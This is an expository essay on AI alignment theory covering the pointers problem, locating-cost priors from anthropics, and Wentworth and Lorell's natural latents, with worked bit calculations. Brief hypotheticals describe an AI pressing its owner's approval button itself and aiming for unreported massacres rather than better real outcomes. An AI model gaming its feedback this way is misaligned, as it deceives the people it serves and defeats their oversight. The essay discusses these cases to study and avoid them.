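# Locating cost, natural abstractions and what an agent should value

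## Pointing at valued things inside a model of physics

An agent that plans needs a world model, meaning an internal description of how its surroundings work, and a standard for which outcomes are better. People use the same everyday concepts for both. Someone who wants to keep a strawberry safe also thinks of the kitchen as a place with strawberries and plates in it. An artificial agent's world model could instead be a physics simulation containing only fields and particles, and it would then be unclear what in the model a value about strawberries refers to. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have looked for general rules for connecting values to such a model. One candidate rule selects whatever takes the fewest bits of information to find inside the model. This seems to favour large, lasting, widely recorded objects over stray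 particles and arbitrary collections, but whether people also care about those objects is an open question.

Suppose an agent is instructed to protect one particular strawberry, the one on the blue plate. The agent's model contains the state of every field at every point and a rule for computing the next moment. The strawberry is somewhere in that model, as roughly 10²⁴ atoms. A list of those atoms would be extremely long, and it would soon be wrong because the fruit steadily loses water to the air. An agent guarding the listed atoms would end up trying to protect water vapour that had left the strawberry.

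The agent needs a pointer, which is a rule that takes any state of the simulated world and returns the part or quantity that the value is about. All the difficulty is in writing this rule. If s is the full physical state, the pointer is a function f, and the value depends on s only through f(s). For the strawberry, f(s) might be 1 when the fruit is whole and 0 when it is not.

### Why good predictions do not supply the pointer

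A model can be very accurate without making it obvious how to point at a valued thing inside it. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows why in a very small world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. In the example, scientists see none of this and have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps. The scientists find this pattern on 0.01%, a hundred times as often, so they suppose that some object travels from one sensor to the other.

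They then train a model that fills a grid at random, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what the sensors would read. The model reproduces the surprising frequency. Gliders cross its grid, but its variables are cells, and none represents a glider.

Adding a variable for gliders, or any other label for patterns on the grid, would not change the model's predictions, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one pointer to another. ARC expects the same problem with "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory, and proposes identifying the strawberry as the usual cause of a correlation among observations.

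Labelled examples help, but they don't fully determine which concept the owner means. The owner could show the agent many objects and press a button for each real strawberry. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, lists other concepts that can sort the same examples just as well: objects that come from strawberry farms, objects that make the agent's model of the user think of strawberries, or any chain of events that ends with a press of the button. These concepts agree while the agent only watches, but once it acts, it can press the button itself without producing a strawberry.

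### The pointers problem

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, analysed the difficulty using an idealised agent that stands in for a human. The agent has a causal model, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and it picks the actions with the highest expected utility. Most of the variables are latent, meaning that the agent infers them rather than observing them directly. A person's eyes detect light, for example, and the person infers trees, cars and other people's moods from it. Human values are mostly about these inferred things, so Wentworth makes utility a function of latent variables.

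People care about how things really are, including things they will never check. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Most of the pictures would not show a massacre in a remote country, so the person ranks worlds with and without it about the same. If the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, the person ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that people object to massacres in the news, and aim for massacres that go unreported. An agent should therefore try to improve the real state of affairs, not the person's estimate of it. But the latent variable a person values may not correspond to anything real. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts and want the ghosts really to be happy, but no arrangement of particles would count as success or failure.

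Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another agent's world model, correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model, and what "correspond" means here. An AI that adopts the human's model inherits the human's errors and predicts badly, but if it keeps its own, better model, the quantities the human cares about may have no definition there. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) earlier described a similar problem for a single agent. When the agent replaces its model of the world, its old goal may be undefined in the new one, and it has to resolve this before it can plan.

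Wentworth sees some hope of solving the problem. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree improves predictions about the next. An alien with a very different world model could notice this too. Some latent variables therefore seem to match structures in the world, and we might be able to identify which ones with a general theory.

There are two common doubts about whether such a theory is needed. The first is that a capable AI will learn what people mean by "strawberry" from its training data anyway. It probably will, but a system can know what someone means and still act on something else, so the rule that steers it has to refer to the strawberry too. The second, more fundamental doubt is that people have preferences about how their values should carry over into a new picture of the world. People who stop believing in ghosts drop some of their concerns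 and redirect others, and they might not accept an outside formula that did this for them. If so, even a very good matching rule would only be advice that they could reject. The problem remains unsolved in either case, and *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes*, an overview from August 2026, still lists it under value learning.

### Measuring information

The proposal to prefer what is cheap to find rests on a few ideas from information theory.

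| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bit | The information in a choice between two equally likely options; a choice among N such options takes log₂ N bits | Picking one strawberry out of eight takes 3 bits |
| Description length | The number of bits in the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces or picks out a thing | A million zeros need only a short loop; a million coin tosses need about a million bits |
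| Entropy | The average uncertainty about a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) | A fair coin has 1 bit; a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 |
| Mutual information | How many bits knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another, I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) | Two photographs of one fair toss share 1 bit; two separate tosses share none |
| Conditional independence | X and Y are independent given Z when P(x,y\|z) = P(x\|z) P(y\|z) | Two streets tend to be wet on the same days, but for someone who knows whether it rained, one street is no further guide to the other |
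| Latent variable | A quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe | The ripeness of a strawberry, inferred from its colour, smell and softness |

We can quantify most of this for the two sensors in the Game of Life. ARC gives the frequencies, and the bit counts follow from the definitions. Sensor B is nearly always quiet, so its entropy is only about 0.0114 bits per timestep. Knowing whether A fired 100 steps earlier reduces that by about 0.0005 bits, roughly a twentieth. This is an average, and the link is much stronger when A fires. B then has a 10% chance of firing 100 steps later, compared with 0.1% normally. The latent variable is whether a glider came down the diagonal, and given its value, A and B are approximately independent.

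Description length and entropy are easy to confuse because both are measured in bits. Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so someone has to supply the probabilities, whereas description length is a property of a single object and depends on the choice of programming language. Coding theory relates the two. An ideal code gives an outcome of probability p a codeword of about −log₂ p bits, so likelier outcomes get shorter codewords.

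### World, locator and decoder

A program that picks something out of a simulated universe has three parts. The world model runs the physics, the locator finds the right structure in the result, and the decoder turns the physical state found there into the wanted information. For the strawberry, the locator has to narrow the whole universe down to a few cubic centimetres above a blue plate and follow the fruit as it moves. The decoder has to turn the arrangement of molecules there into "whole" or "not whole".

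Marcus Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) uses this kind of accounting to compare theories of physics. One program generates the universe, another extracts an observer's experience from it, and the best theory is the pair with the smallest total length. Both lengths have to count because either program can be made very short by moving information into the other. A tiny program can write the counting numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), and the resulting string contains every finite pattern, including a complete recording of any finite universe. But the address of our universe in that string takes about as many bits as the recording itself, so the tiny program doesn't reduce the total. If the second program's length were not counted, that program could simply contain the observer's experience and ignore the universe.

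For an agent that already has its world model, the physics program is the same length for every candidate, so the comparison depends only on the locating cost. This is the combined length L, in bits, of the locator and decoder, given the world model. The locating-cost prior gives each candidate a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and a candidate that needs ten more bits than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. One way to explain the formula is that tossing a fair coin for each bit of a program produces any particular program of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ.

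No general procedure computes the length of the shortest program, so any figure for a real object is an estimate, usually an upper bound. The figure also depends on the programming language. If a translator between two languages takes 200 bits, an object's locating cost can differ by up to about 200 bits between them. That difference hardly affects a comparison between a strawberry and a random scatter of a million atoms, but it could easily reverse one between a strawberry and the plate.

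Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* already uses something close to this prior. It defines a goal for an AI that depends on finding certain strings of data, such as a question stored on a computer, inside a simulated physics. The scheme samples pairs of programs, one that splits a state of the world into the string and everything else, and one that puts the two back together. Simpler and faster pairs get more weight. Searches can also share information. For example, a common part might describe how to read a particular laptop's memory out of the physics, so that each search only has to supply a date and a memory range. These strings have known contents or a known signature, so a check can catch a wrong location. A strawberry has no such signature, so finding what someone values in this way depends considerably more on the weighting.

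### Three questions and the claim that joins them

Even if something is easy to locate in a model of physics, we still have to ask whether it is a real thing and, if it is, whether it is the thing we meant.

An object's locating cost is the length of the program needed to point to it, given a world model and a language. It doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and the program need not use concepts such as "strawberry". Suppose that a trillion strawberries have ever existed. A program that can already recognise strawberries needs only about 40 more bits to specify the one on a plate, but recognising strawberries in a model of quantum fields may take a great many bits. Another program could instead give a position, a time and a radius. It might be far shorter, but it would keep pointing at the same spot after someone had moved the strawberry.

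A concept is good, in this sense, if it is useful to anyone who has to predict the world with limited memory. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) describes a good concept as one that "binds to" reality, meaning that an agent has captured some structure in compact form and can use it to recognise new instances and predict their properties. Wentworth's later work on natural latents tries to make this exact. A 2025 progress report, *The Plan*, describes that work as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the subject so far. There are still few worked examples. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises the literature for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins and seldom discussing friendship or loyalty, which are nearer to what people value. One reader of the post proposed chairs as a hard case, because stools, recliners and airline seats have little in common except that a person can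 sit on them.

Neither program length nor predictive usefulness settles by definition what deserves to be valued. "Strawberry" is an excellent concept, but it doesn't explain why one strawberry in a bowl matters more than the others, which might be because a child grew it.

The claim under test is that, given an accurate model of physics, the structures that are easy to locate are also the ones that good concepts pick out and that people value. If this were true, a designer could solve most of the pointers problem with one short rule. Otherwise, the agent may pursue a proxy, something conspicuous that usually accompanies the valued thing but can occur without it.

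The claim has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the structures in the universe with the lowest locating cost are the valuable ones. This is hard to believe, because the universe is full of stars, which are easy to locate but not especially valuable. In the weak form, the designer first narrows the field with examples or a description, then uses locating cost only to choose among the candidates that still fit. This form is much more plausible, and it is the one a designer would need. But it still has trouble with words like "ghost" that refer to nothing, because a rule that picks the candidate with the lowest locating cost will pick something whenever there are any candidates.

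No published work appears to test either form of the claim directly. Hutter's accounting is about prediction, Leake and Persson's is about finding data, and the work on natural latents is about concepts, so a comparison between locating cost, concepts and value has to be derived from their definitions.

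## What makes an object cheap or expensive to locate

The idea of a locating cost comes from anthropics, the study of what people can infer from being observers at one place and time rather than another. Members of everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which every possible universe exists, wanted a way to weight all the observers in all those universes. Wei Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, considered giving each observer the full weight of its universe, with simpler universes weighing more. He rejected this at once, because nearly all the weight would go to very short programs that only count upwards, like the one in Hutter's example. Another of his options divided a universe's weight by the number N of observers in it. This is already a locating cost, because dividing by N has the same effect as adding log₂ N bits, enough to give the observer's place on a list.

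In *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, Hal Finney (1999) restated Dai's approach as a sum of two costs, one for creating a mind and one for finding it in the output. He applied this to an old puzzle about a vat of water the size of a brain. The water has so many molecular collisions that someone could pick out a few whose timing matches the firing of a person's neurons, and the water would then seem to be thinking. But the program that picks the collisions would need to contain something like a full simulation of the neurons, so nearly all of the pattern comes from the program and hardly any from the water. The chosen collisions are a gerrymandered object, an arbitrary collection of parts held together only by a list. Two days later, in *Information content of the brain*, Finney estimated that the counting program takes about 100 bits, but that specifying where its output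 contains a record of one brain's whole life takes about 10³⁹ bits.

Finney's later *Summary of UDASSA* uses the view's usual name, short for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution weights each string of bits by the chance that a random program prints it, and the assumption is that people should expect to be observers with a high weight. Finney suspected that most of the weight of observers like us comes from two-part programs, in which the first part creates a universe and the second selects the observer. Paul Christiano reached the same view in 2011 and credited Dai in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*. He wrote a person's shortest description as a pair (U, x), where U is the universe and x is the person's location in it. Distant locations take more bits to specify, so the total weight of all observers stays finite even in an infinite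 universe.

Hutter's comparison of physical theories also counts the bits needed to locate an observer, which he estimated by sorting and counting objects. Roughly 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so if they are sorted by age, giving the Sun's position in the list takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking out one person among seven billion takes another 33. These numbers are tiny compared with the number of bits a good theory of physics saves, so Hutter saw no objection to theories that put us at an ordinary spot in an enormous universe.

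The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the two parts as a world and a claw that reaches in and pulls out an observer's data. He doubts that anyone can say much about the claw. The shortest program may not divide neatly into these parts, because the same code could do both jobs. For instance, the physics program might also serve as an address, making one arbitrary spot in the universe very easy to locate. An agent that already has its world model avoids most of this difficulty, since the physics program is fixed, but its locator could still use that program as an address.

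Carlsmith's other doubt is harder to answer. He imagines a row of ten identical people in hats. The hats get larger from right to left, and every second one has a pigeon on it. The person with the lowest locating cost might be the one with the largest hat, the one beside a certain pigeon or someone else entirely, depending on which locator has the shortest code. A claim that the locating-cost prior favours some class of objects therefore means little until someone specifies how the locator works.

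### Position, description and tracking

The most direct locator is a set of coordinates. If an object fills one part in N of the universe, locating it takes about log₂ N bits, because the program can keep halving the space until the remaining region is the size of the object. The observable universe has a volume of roughly 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, so picking out a region the size of a strawberry takes about 283 bits. A region the size of an atom takes 367 bits, and one the size of the Sun takes 178. Time works the same way. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so it takes 39 bits to pick out the week in which a strawberry is ripe and 24 to pick out the thousand years for which a tree stood.

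Coordinates therefore favour large, long-lasting objects. Similarly, Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, took an observer's weight to depend partly on the fraction of the universe's resources that the observer uses. This would also give extra weight to a mind running on a thicker or duplicated computer. He predicted that if people learned to miniaturise minds or speed them up, we should be surprised to find ourselves among those minds, unless there were enough of them to make up for their lower weight.

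Plain coordinates are a poor way to follow anything that moves. The Earth travels about 30 kilometres a second around the Sun, so a strawberry would leave a fixed box three centimetres wide in about a microsecond. Coordinates also don't reflect how noticeable an object is, so a pebble a kilometre underground takes as many bits to locate as a strawberry of the same size on a plate.

Alternatively, the locator can search by description. It applies a test to everything in the simulated history and, if several things pass, uses an index to choose among them. The locating cost is the length of the test plus log₂ of the number of things that pass. Hutter's figures for one person add up to 111 bits, all of them for the index. The program must also contain tests for recognising stars, planets and people, which could be far longer than the index. Finney, in *Information content of the brain*, proposed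 finding a human brain by comparing everything in the simulation with a template, which he conservatively estimated at between 10¹³ and 2 × 10²⁷ bits. The 33 bits needed to pick out one person from all the others are negligible compared with a template of that size.

Searching by description favours things that are unique or extreme. On a list of stars by age, locating the oldest star takes almost no bits beyond the test for being a star, while locating a typical star such as the Sun takes about 75 bits more. The oldest star therefore gets about 10²² times the Sun's weight. Lists by mass or brightness would give the same advantage to other stars, and the method doesn't specify which list to use.

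A program can also find an object once and then track it. *UDASSA*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, suggests this for minds. Instead of giving a new address for every moment of a life, the program would find one moment and follow the mind from there. Rice guesses that the number of bits needed would still grow in proportion to the length of the life. That seems too high for an object with a clear boundary, because the simulation already contains the object's path and the tracker only has to follow it. A strawberry that dries out a little, or that someone carries across the kitchen, adds no bits. If someone cuts it in half, the tracker needs one more bit to say which half to follow, and if someone blends it, there is nothing left to follow. Tracking therefore works best for objects that stay in one piece and change gradually, whatever their size.

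### A toy world

A row of 2²⁰ cells (about a million) that runs for 2²⁰ steps is a small example for comparing these costs. The program can read the state of every cell at every step. The figures below come from counting the alternatives the locator has to tell apart, not from the literature, and they leave out the few bits that any program needs to get started.

| What the locator has to find | What the program has to contain | Bits |
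|---|---|---|
| One cell at one step | The cell's number (20 bits) and the step's number (20 bits) | 40 |
| A block of 2¹⁰ cells that lasts for 2¹⁰ steps | A rough position (10 bits), a rough time (10 bits) and a routine of R bits that finds the block's edges | 20 + R |
| An arbitrary scatter of 2¹⁰ cells at one step | A choice among all sets of that size, and the step's number | About 11,700 |
| Every cell in state 1, at every step | A test of the cell's state | A few |

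The block needs only a rough address because the program can use markers. Suppose there is a marker at every 1,024th cell on every 1,024th step, for a total of 2²⁰ markers. Wherever the block lies, exactly one marker falls inside it. The program gives that marker's number in 20 bits, and the routine spreads outwards from there until it reaches the block's edges.

The block takes fewer bits to locate than a single cell only if the routine's length, R, is under 20 bits. More generally, locating an object instead of a single cell saves log₂(size × duration) bits, with size in cells and duration in steps. The saving grows with the object, while the routine stays about the same length. A large object therefore takes fewer bits to locate than a cell once the saving exceeds the length of the code that finds the object's edges.

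The scatter has no edges to find, so the program must specify which 1,024 of the 2²⁰ cells it occupies. There are about 2¹¹⁷¹⁰ possible choices, so this takes about 11,710 bits, plus another 20 for the step. Listing the 1,024 addresses would take 20,480 bits, but the program saves almost 8,800 of them because the order doesn't matter. Even if locating the block takes a routine of several hundred bits, the block has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the scatter's weight.

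That gap of more than 10,000 bits comes from the lack of a rule. The set "every 1,024th cell" is just as spread out and has just as many members, but a short loop produces it. A set chosen by a short random-number routine would also take few bits to specify, even though it would look arbitrary to anyone who didn't know the routine. Most scattered sets have no such rule and can only be specified by listing their members.

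A program that locates a moving object can be shorter if it tracks the object instead of recording its path. Suppose the block shifts one cell left or right at random at each step. A program that recorded the path would need one bit per step, or 1,024 bits over the block's lifetime. A program that follows the block's edges doesn't need those bits.

Counting also limits how often Carlsmith's accidental addresses can occur. There are fewer than 2²⁰ programs shorter than 20 bits, and the history contains 2⁴⁰ combinations of cell and step, so at most about one in a million of these combinations can be located in fewer than 20 bits. For a typical cell, the true locating cost is close to 40 bits. But a rule that picks the candidate with the lowest locating cost favors exactly these exceptions, so their rarity gives little protection if one of them is among the candidates.

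### Individuals and kinds

When individual things are located by coordinates, the locating-cost prior broadly favours the macroscopic, meaning things big enough to see. Locating a region the size of a strawberry takes 84 fewer bits than locating a region the size of one of its atoms. But those 84 bits must also cover a routine for finding the strawberry's edges, and they are equivalent to only about ten characters of ordinary text. A routine that short seems very unlikely to find the skin of a fruit in a table of quantum fields, unless the programming language already has most of it built in. A star saves 189 bits over an atom and has a simpler outline, so the argument for favouring large things works better for stars than for strawberries.

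Locating objects by coordinates also gives containers more weight than their contents. A kitchen of 30 cubic metres takes about 20 fewer bits to locate than a strawberry in it, so it gets roughly a million times the weight. This matters even for the weak form of the claim, in which examples first narrow the candidates. If every example the owner shows the agent is a strawberry in that kitchen, the kitchen may still be a candidate.

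The advantage of size disappears when the value is about a kind of thing. To protect strawberries in general, for example, the locator needs a test for strawberries but no index to pick one out. A model of physics presumably has a variable for the electron field, so "every electron" takes very few bits to locate. One particular electron among roughly 10⁸⁰ takes about 266 more. Strawberries need a longer test, but the index for a particular one is only about 40 bits. So a particular strawberry may take fewer bits than a particular electron, even though electrons as a kind certainly take fewer than strawberries as a kind. A rule that chose the kind with the shortest locator would make the agent care about electrons or empty space.

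In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney describes a harder version of the indexing problem. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits into branches whenever a quantum event could go more than one way. An address must then specify the branch as well as the place and time, which could make the locating program enormous. Finney considered this a serious objection, and thought that either the interpretation was false or most branches somehow contained the same people.

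An agent comparing two objects in its own branch can ignore the bits needed to specify the branch, since both objects share them. Those bits matter if the world model contains all the branches and the locator can choose among them. The Sun exists in nearly every branch that split off in the last few thousand years, so specifying a branch that contains it takes few bits. One child's strawberry exists only where a long series of chance events went a particular way, so specifying one of those branches takes many more. The many-worlds picture therefore further favors old, robust objects over recent, accidental ones, which include much of what people care about.

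### Landmarks

When Christiano set out his view, a reader asked whether being near a landmark such as a supermassive black hole would make a person's experiences much more probable. Christiano replied that the theory predicts many such effects. He doubted that landmarks mattered much, because it takes some work to specify what a supermassive black hole is, but he granted that a very easily specified landmark would have this effect.

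In a model of physics, some landmarks probably are that easy. "The point where matter is densest" uses only a quantity already in the model and an instruction to find its maximum. The program can then give other positions relative to that point. Doubling the distance from the landmark multiplies the volume to search by eight, which adds three bits. Any change in distance therefore changes the locating cost, so a person's weight would go up and down during a walk in the park. Rice finds this much less intuitive than the idea that big people count for more, and suggests it may be mostly the same problem as the extra weight for people beside black holes or people with giant arrows pointing at them.

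Landmarks also help locate ordinary objects. Hutter's indexes locate the Earth within the universe in 78 bits, and about 86 more locate a strawberry-sized region within the Earth. The total is about 164 bits, compared with 283 for coordinates that use no landmarks. If the tests for stars and planets take fewer than 119 bits together, the description that uses landmarks is shorter. It also follows the region as the Earth moves, which the fixed box could not do.

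The trouble is that a landmark makes its surroundings cheap to locate whether or not they contain anything of interest. In the toy world, suppose the routine that finds the block's edges takes 10 bits, so that the block costs 30. The cell just outside the block's left edge at its first step might then cost 35, less than the 40 bits for a typical cell, even though its only distinction is being next to the block. Similarly, the patch of air ten centimetres to the left of the strawberry costs only slightly more than the strawberry.

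Landmarks can also supply part of the decoder. Rice discusses a thought experiment that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits to his former student Andy Drucker. A computer simulates a person's brain entirely in encrypted form, and the only copy of the key is in another galaxy. To anyone near the computer, the process looks like random strings turning into other random strings. A program with access to the whole simulated universe can fetch the key, but it needs a second address to locate it. Rice adds that destroying the key would not prevent this, because the program could look it up at an earlier time.

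An encrypted brain can have a low locating cost even if nobody in its own galaxy could recognise it, because locating cost depends on what is available to a program that can read every part of the world at every time. No inhabitant of the world can do that. This is a reason to doubt that low locating cost and being widely recorded go together, since having many copies of a fact makes it easier for people to learn, but a program that can read everything needs only one copy.

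### The quark objection

Carlsmith asks why, if the theory is right, he is not a quark. The shortest locators should use terms the physics already supplies, and "observer" is not one of them. A locator that picked data at random would almost never pick one person's experience, and one that searched for observers would need a long and philosophically difficult definition of "observer". A supporter could reply that observers must be easier to specify than they seem, since we are observers. Carlsmith regards this as adjusting the theory after a failed prediction. He admits that rival theories in anthropics don't explain why anyone is an observer either, but they don't offer the same means of predicting it.

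Finney had noticed the same difficulty. His *Summary of UDASSA* acknowledges that if people are likely to be high-weight objects, it seems that someone might be a table, or the number 3. He answered by comparing weights only among objects whose nature and complexity are similar to our own. Rice suggests leaving the number 3 in and using a utility function that doesn't depend on it, because nobody cares what happens to it.

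Both answers use something besides locating cost to exclude the unwanted candidates. This is a small addition in anthropics, because anyone asking the question already knows that they are an observer. An agent looking for what its owner values has no such knowledge, so it has no reason to pass over the quark unless someone gives it examples or a description. This defeats the strong form of the claim, that the structures with the lowest locating cost are the valuable ones. The weak form still stands, but it needs the examples to exclude quarks, electrons and stars before the bits are counted.

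Dai gave up the view in 2007, partly because program length can be measured with infinitely many universal machines and none is clearly the right one. His other reason, which he reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, is about value. In his thought experiment, a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you. Every copy must then guess whether the die landed on 0, and a correct guess wins financial support for your family.

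Counting copies, you should be 91% confident that it did, since 91 of the 100 copies across the ten outcomes are in the one where it did. Dai would still guess that it didn't, because his family then gets the money in nine outcomes out of ten, and the number of copies makes no difference to them. He concluded that a decision should depend on the weight of the outcomes a person cares about, and that this weight can express how much the person cares. On that reading, the weights may differ between people, and nobody has a reason to value something just because a short program can find it.

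## Natural latents and condensation as accounts of good concepts

Two agents could each have short programs for locating things and still divide up the world differently, so locating cost gives no reason to expect them to share concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. In practice, people seem to share concepts easily. Infants learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it. But identical predictions don't guarantee shared concepts, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known.

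In Wentworth and Lorell's setting, two agents, Alice and Bob, model the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probability to every combination of values, but each uses their own latent variable to explain how the parts are connected. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of one fair coin toss, each with its own random grain. Alice's latent is the side that landed up. Bob has no concept of a coin, and his latent is the whole first photograph, including the grain. The first photograph shows which side landed up, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but his isn't a function of hers because the side doesn't determine the grain. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

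### Mediation and redundancy

Both agents' latents must satisfy mediation, which means that the latent Λ explains the whole connection between the two parts, so X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent given Λ. Both latents in the example do this. Someone who knows which side landed up learns nothing more about one photograph by seeing the other. The other latent is the first photograph itself, and someone who already has it can't learn anything more about it from the second. The mediation error is the information that the parts still share given the latent, I(X₁;X₂|Λ), in bits.

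A latent is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing just one part. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which anyone can work out from any small patch of a picture of it. Alice's latent is redundant because either photograph shows the side, but Bob's isn't, because the second photograph doesn't show the first one's grain. A latent that satisfies both conditions, as Alice's does, is a natural latent.

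### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant variable R, even if the two come from different models. Since R is redundant, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given a value λ of the mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given λ. Suppose R has some value with probability p given λ. The probability that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both have that value is p, because they are equal, and also p², because they are independent. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. R therefore has only one possible value for each λ, which makes it a function of Λ.

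When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

To see why, suppose someone knows Λ and then looks at X₁. At most H(R|X₁) bits of uncertainty about R remain. The uncertainty removed is the information about R that X₁ adds to Λ. Because X₂ nearly determines R, all but at most H(R|X₂) bits of that information are also information about X₂. Given Λ, X₁ provides no more than I(X₁;X₂|Λ) bits about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove the same bound with diagrams and write it as the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

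Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Because it is redundant, every other mediator determines it, so no mediator contains less information. Because it is also a mediator, it determines every redundant variable, so no redundant variable contains more. If Bob's latent is natural too, the two latents determine each other and can differ only in their labels, as when Alice writes heads as 1 and Bob writes it as 0.

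This gives Alice her guarantee, since Bob's latent has to be a mediator and therefore determines hers. Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, as he did with the first photograph, or X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases, then it can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, which makes it redundant. So a mediator is guaranteed to be a function of every other mediator exactly when it is a natural latent.

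The guarantee covers only what information Bob has. Extracting Alice's latent from his might take a very long program, and he might never use it as a concept. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons why many agents would use natural latents. An agent that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel saves space by sending the smallest mediator, and an agent that can't rely on any single input benefits from tracking information that several inputs share. Even then, the agents would have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

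### A coin of unknown bias

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a biased coin and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is a mediator, because the batches are independent for anyone who knows it. The first batch's median is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch nearly always has the same median unless the bias is close to a half. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

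For someone who knows the bias, the uncertainty about the median is therefore at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, since one of them is zero. A normal approximation puts the actual uncertainty at about 0.04 bits. With h bits of uncertainty, the best guess is wrong at most h/2 of the time, so the 0.058-bit bound means that someone who knows the bias can name the median correctly at least 97% of the time.

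The median is a poor mediator, though. By the same approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits, because the fraction of heads in one predicts the fraction in the other well. The median accounts for only about 0.9 of those bits. The bias is a good mediator, but it is a real number, so no finite batch can determine it exactly.

Carol does better than either with a compromise, sorting the first batch's fraction of heads into eight equal bands. The band has a redundancy error of about 0.35 bits, and the batches still share about 1.2 bits once the band is known. Narrower bands would leave less shared but would be harder to identify reliably from the second batch. With a million flips in each batch, the total information they share rises to about 8.9 bits, while the errors of the best bands stay about the same size. So for a continuous quantity, the errors become small only relative to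 the amount of information shared.

### Temperature

The standard physical example is a gas in a sealed container that has settled to an even temperature. Wentworth and Lorell divide it into chunks that are small compared with the container but still contain huge numbers of molecules. Measuring one chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and with 10¹⁸ molecules the estimate should be good to about one part in a billion. Since every chunk gives almost the same answer, temperature is approximately redundant. It is also approximately a mediator. Molecular collisions are chaotic, so once the temperature is known, knowing the exact positions and speeds in one chunk barely helps predict those in another, provided the chunks aren't too close together.

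The same reasoning applies to a system at two different times. If some features of the system nearly always last for a certain period while everything else gets scrambled, those features are an approximate natural latent between the states at the start and end of that period. In the sealed gas, for instance, the number of molecules and their total energy last, while the individual speeds do not.

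### When there is no natural latent

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one requires that some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, which makes certain combinations of values impossible, and that X₁ and X₂ have no other connection. In a table of probabilities with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂, the nonzero entries must therefore form separate blocks, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent within each block. The natural latent is the label of the block.

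Suppose the second photograph of the coin is so blurred that it shows the wrong side 10% of the time. Every combination of sides is now possible, so no exact natural latent exists, and the approximate ones have large errors. Using the side in the first photograph as the latent gives a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, and using no latent gives a mediation error of 0.53 bits. If the second photograph shows the wrong side only 1% of the time, the redundancy error falls to 0.08 bits.

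Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the agents already agree on how to divide the world into parts. A different division can give a different natural latent. For example, a world might consist of four random bits, a, b, c and d, where a always equals b and c always equals d. If the parts are (a, c) and (b, d), the natural latent contains two bits. If the parts are (a, b) and (c, d), they share no information, and the natural latent is empty.

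The size of the parts also matters. *Dog* would fail redundancy if each part were a single animal, because one dog is a poor guide to dogs in general. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier introduction to the theory, instead uses random groups of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs, each large enough to give a decent estimate of what dogs are like. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell get a much better error bound for a biased die by splitting 1,000 rolls into two groups of 500 than by treating each roll as a separate part.

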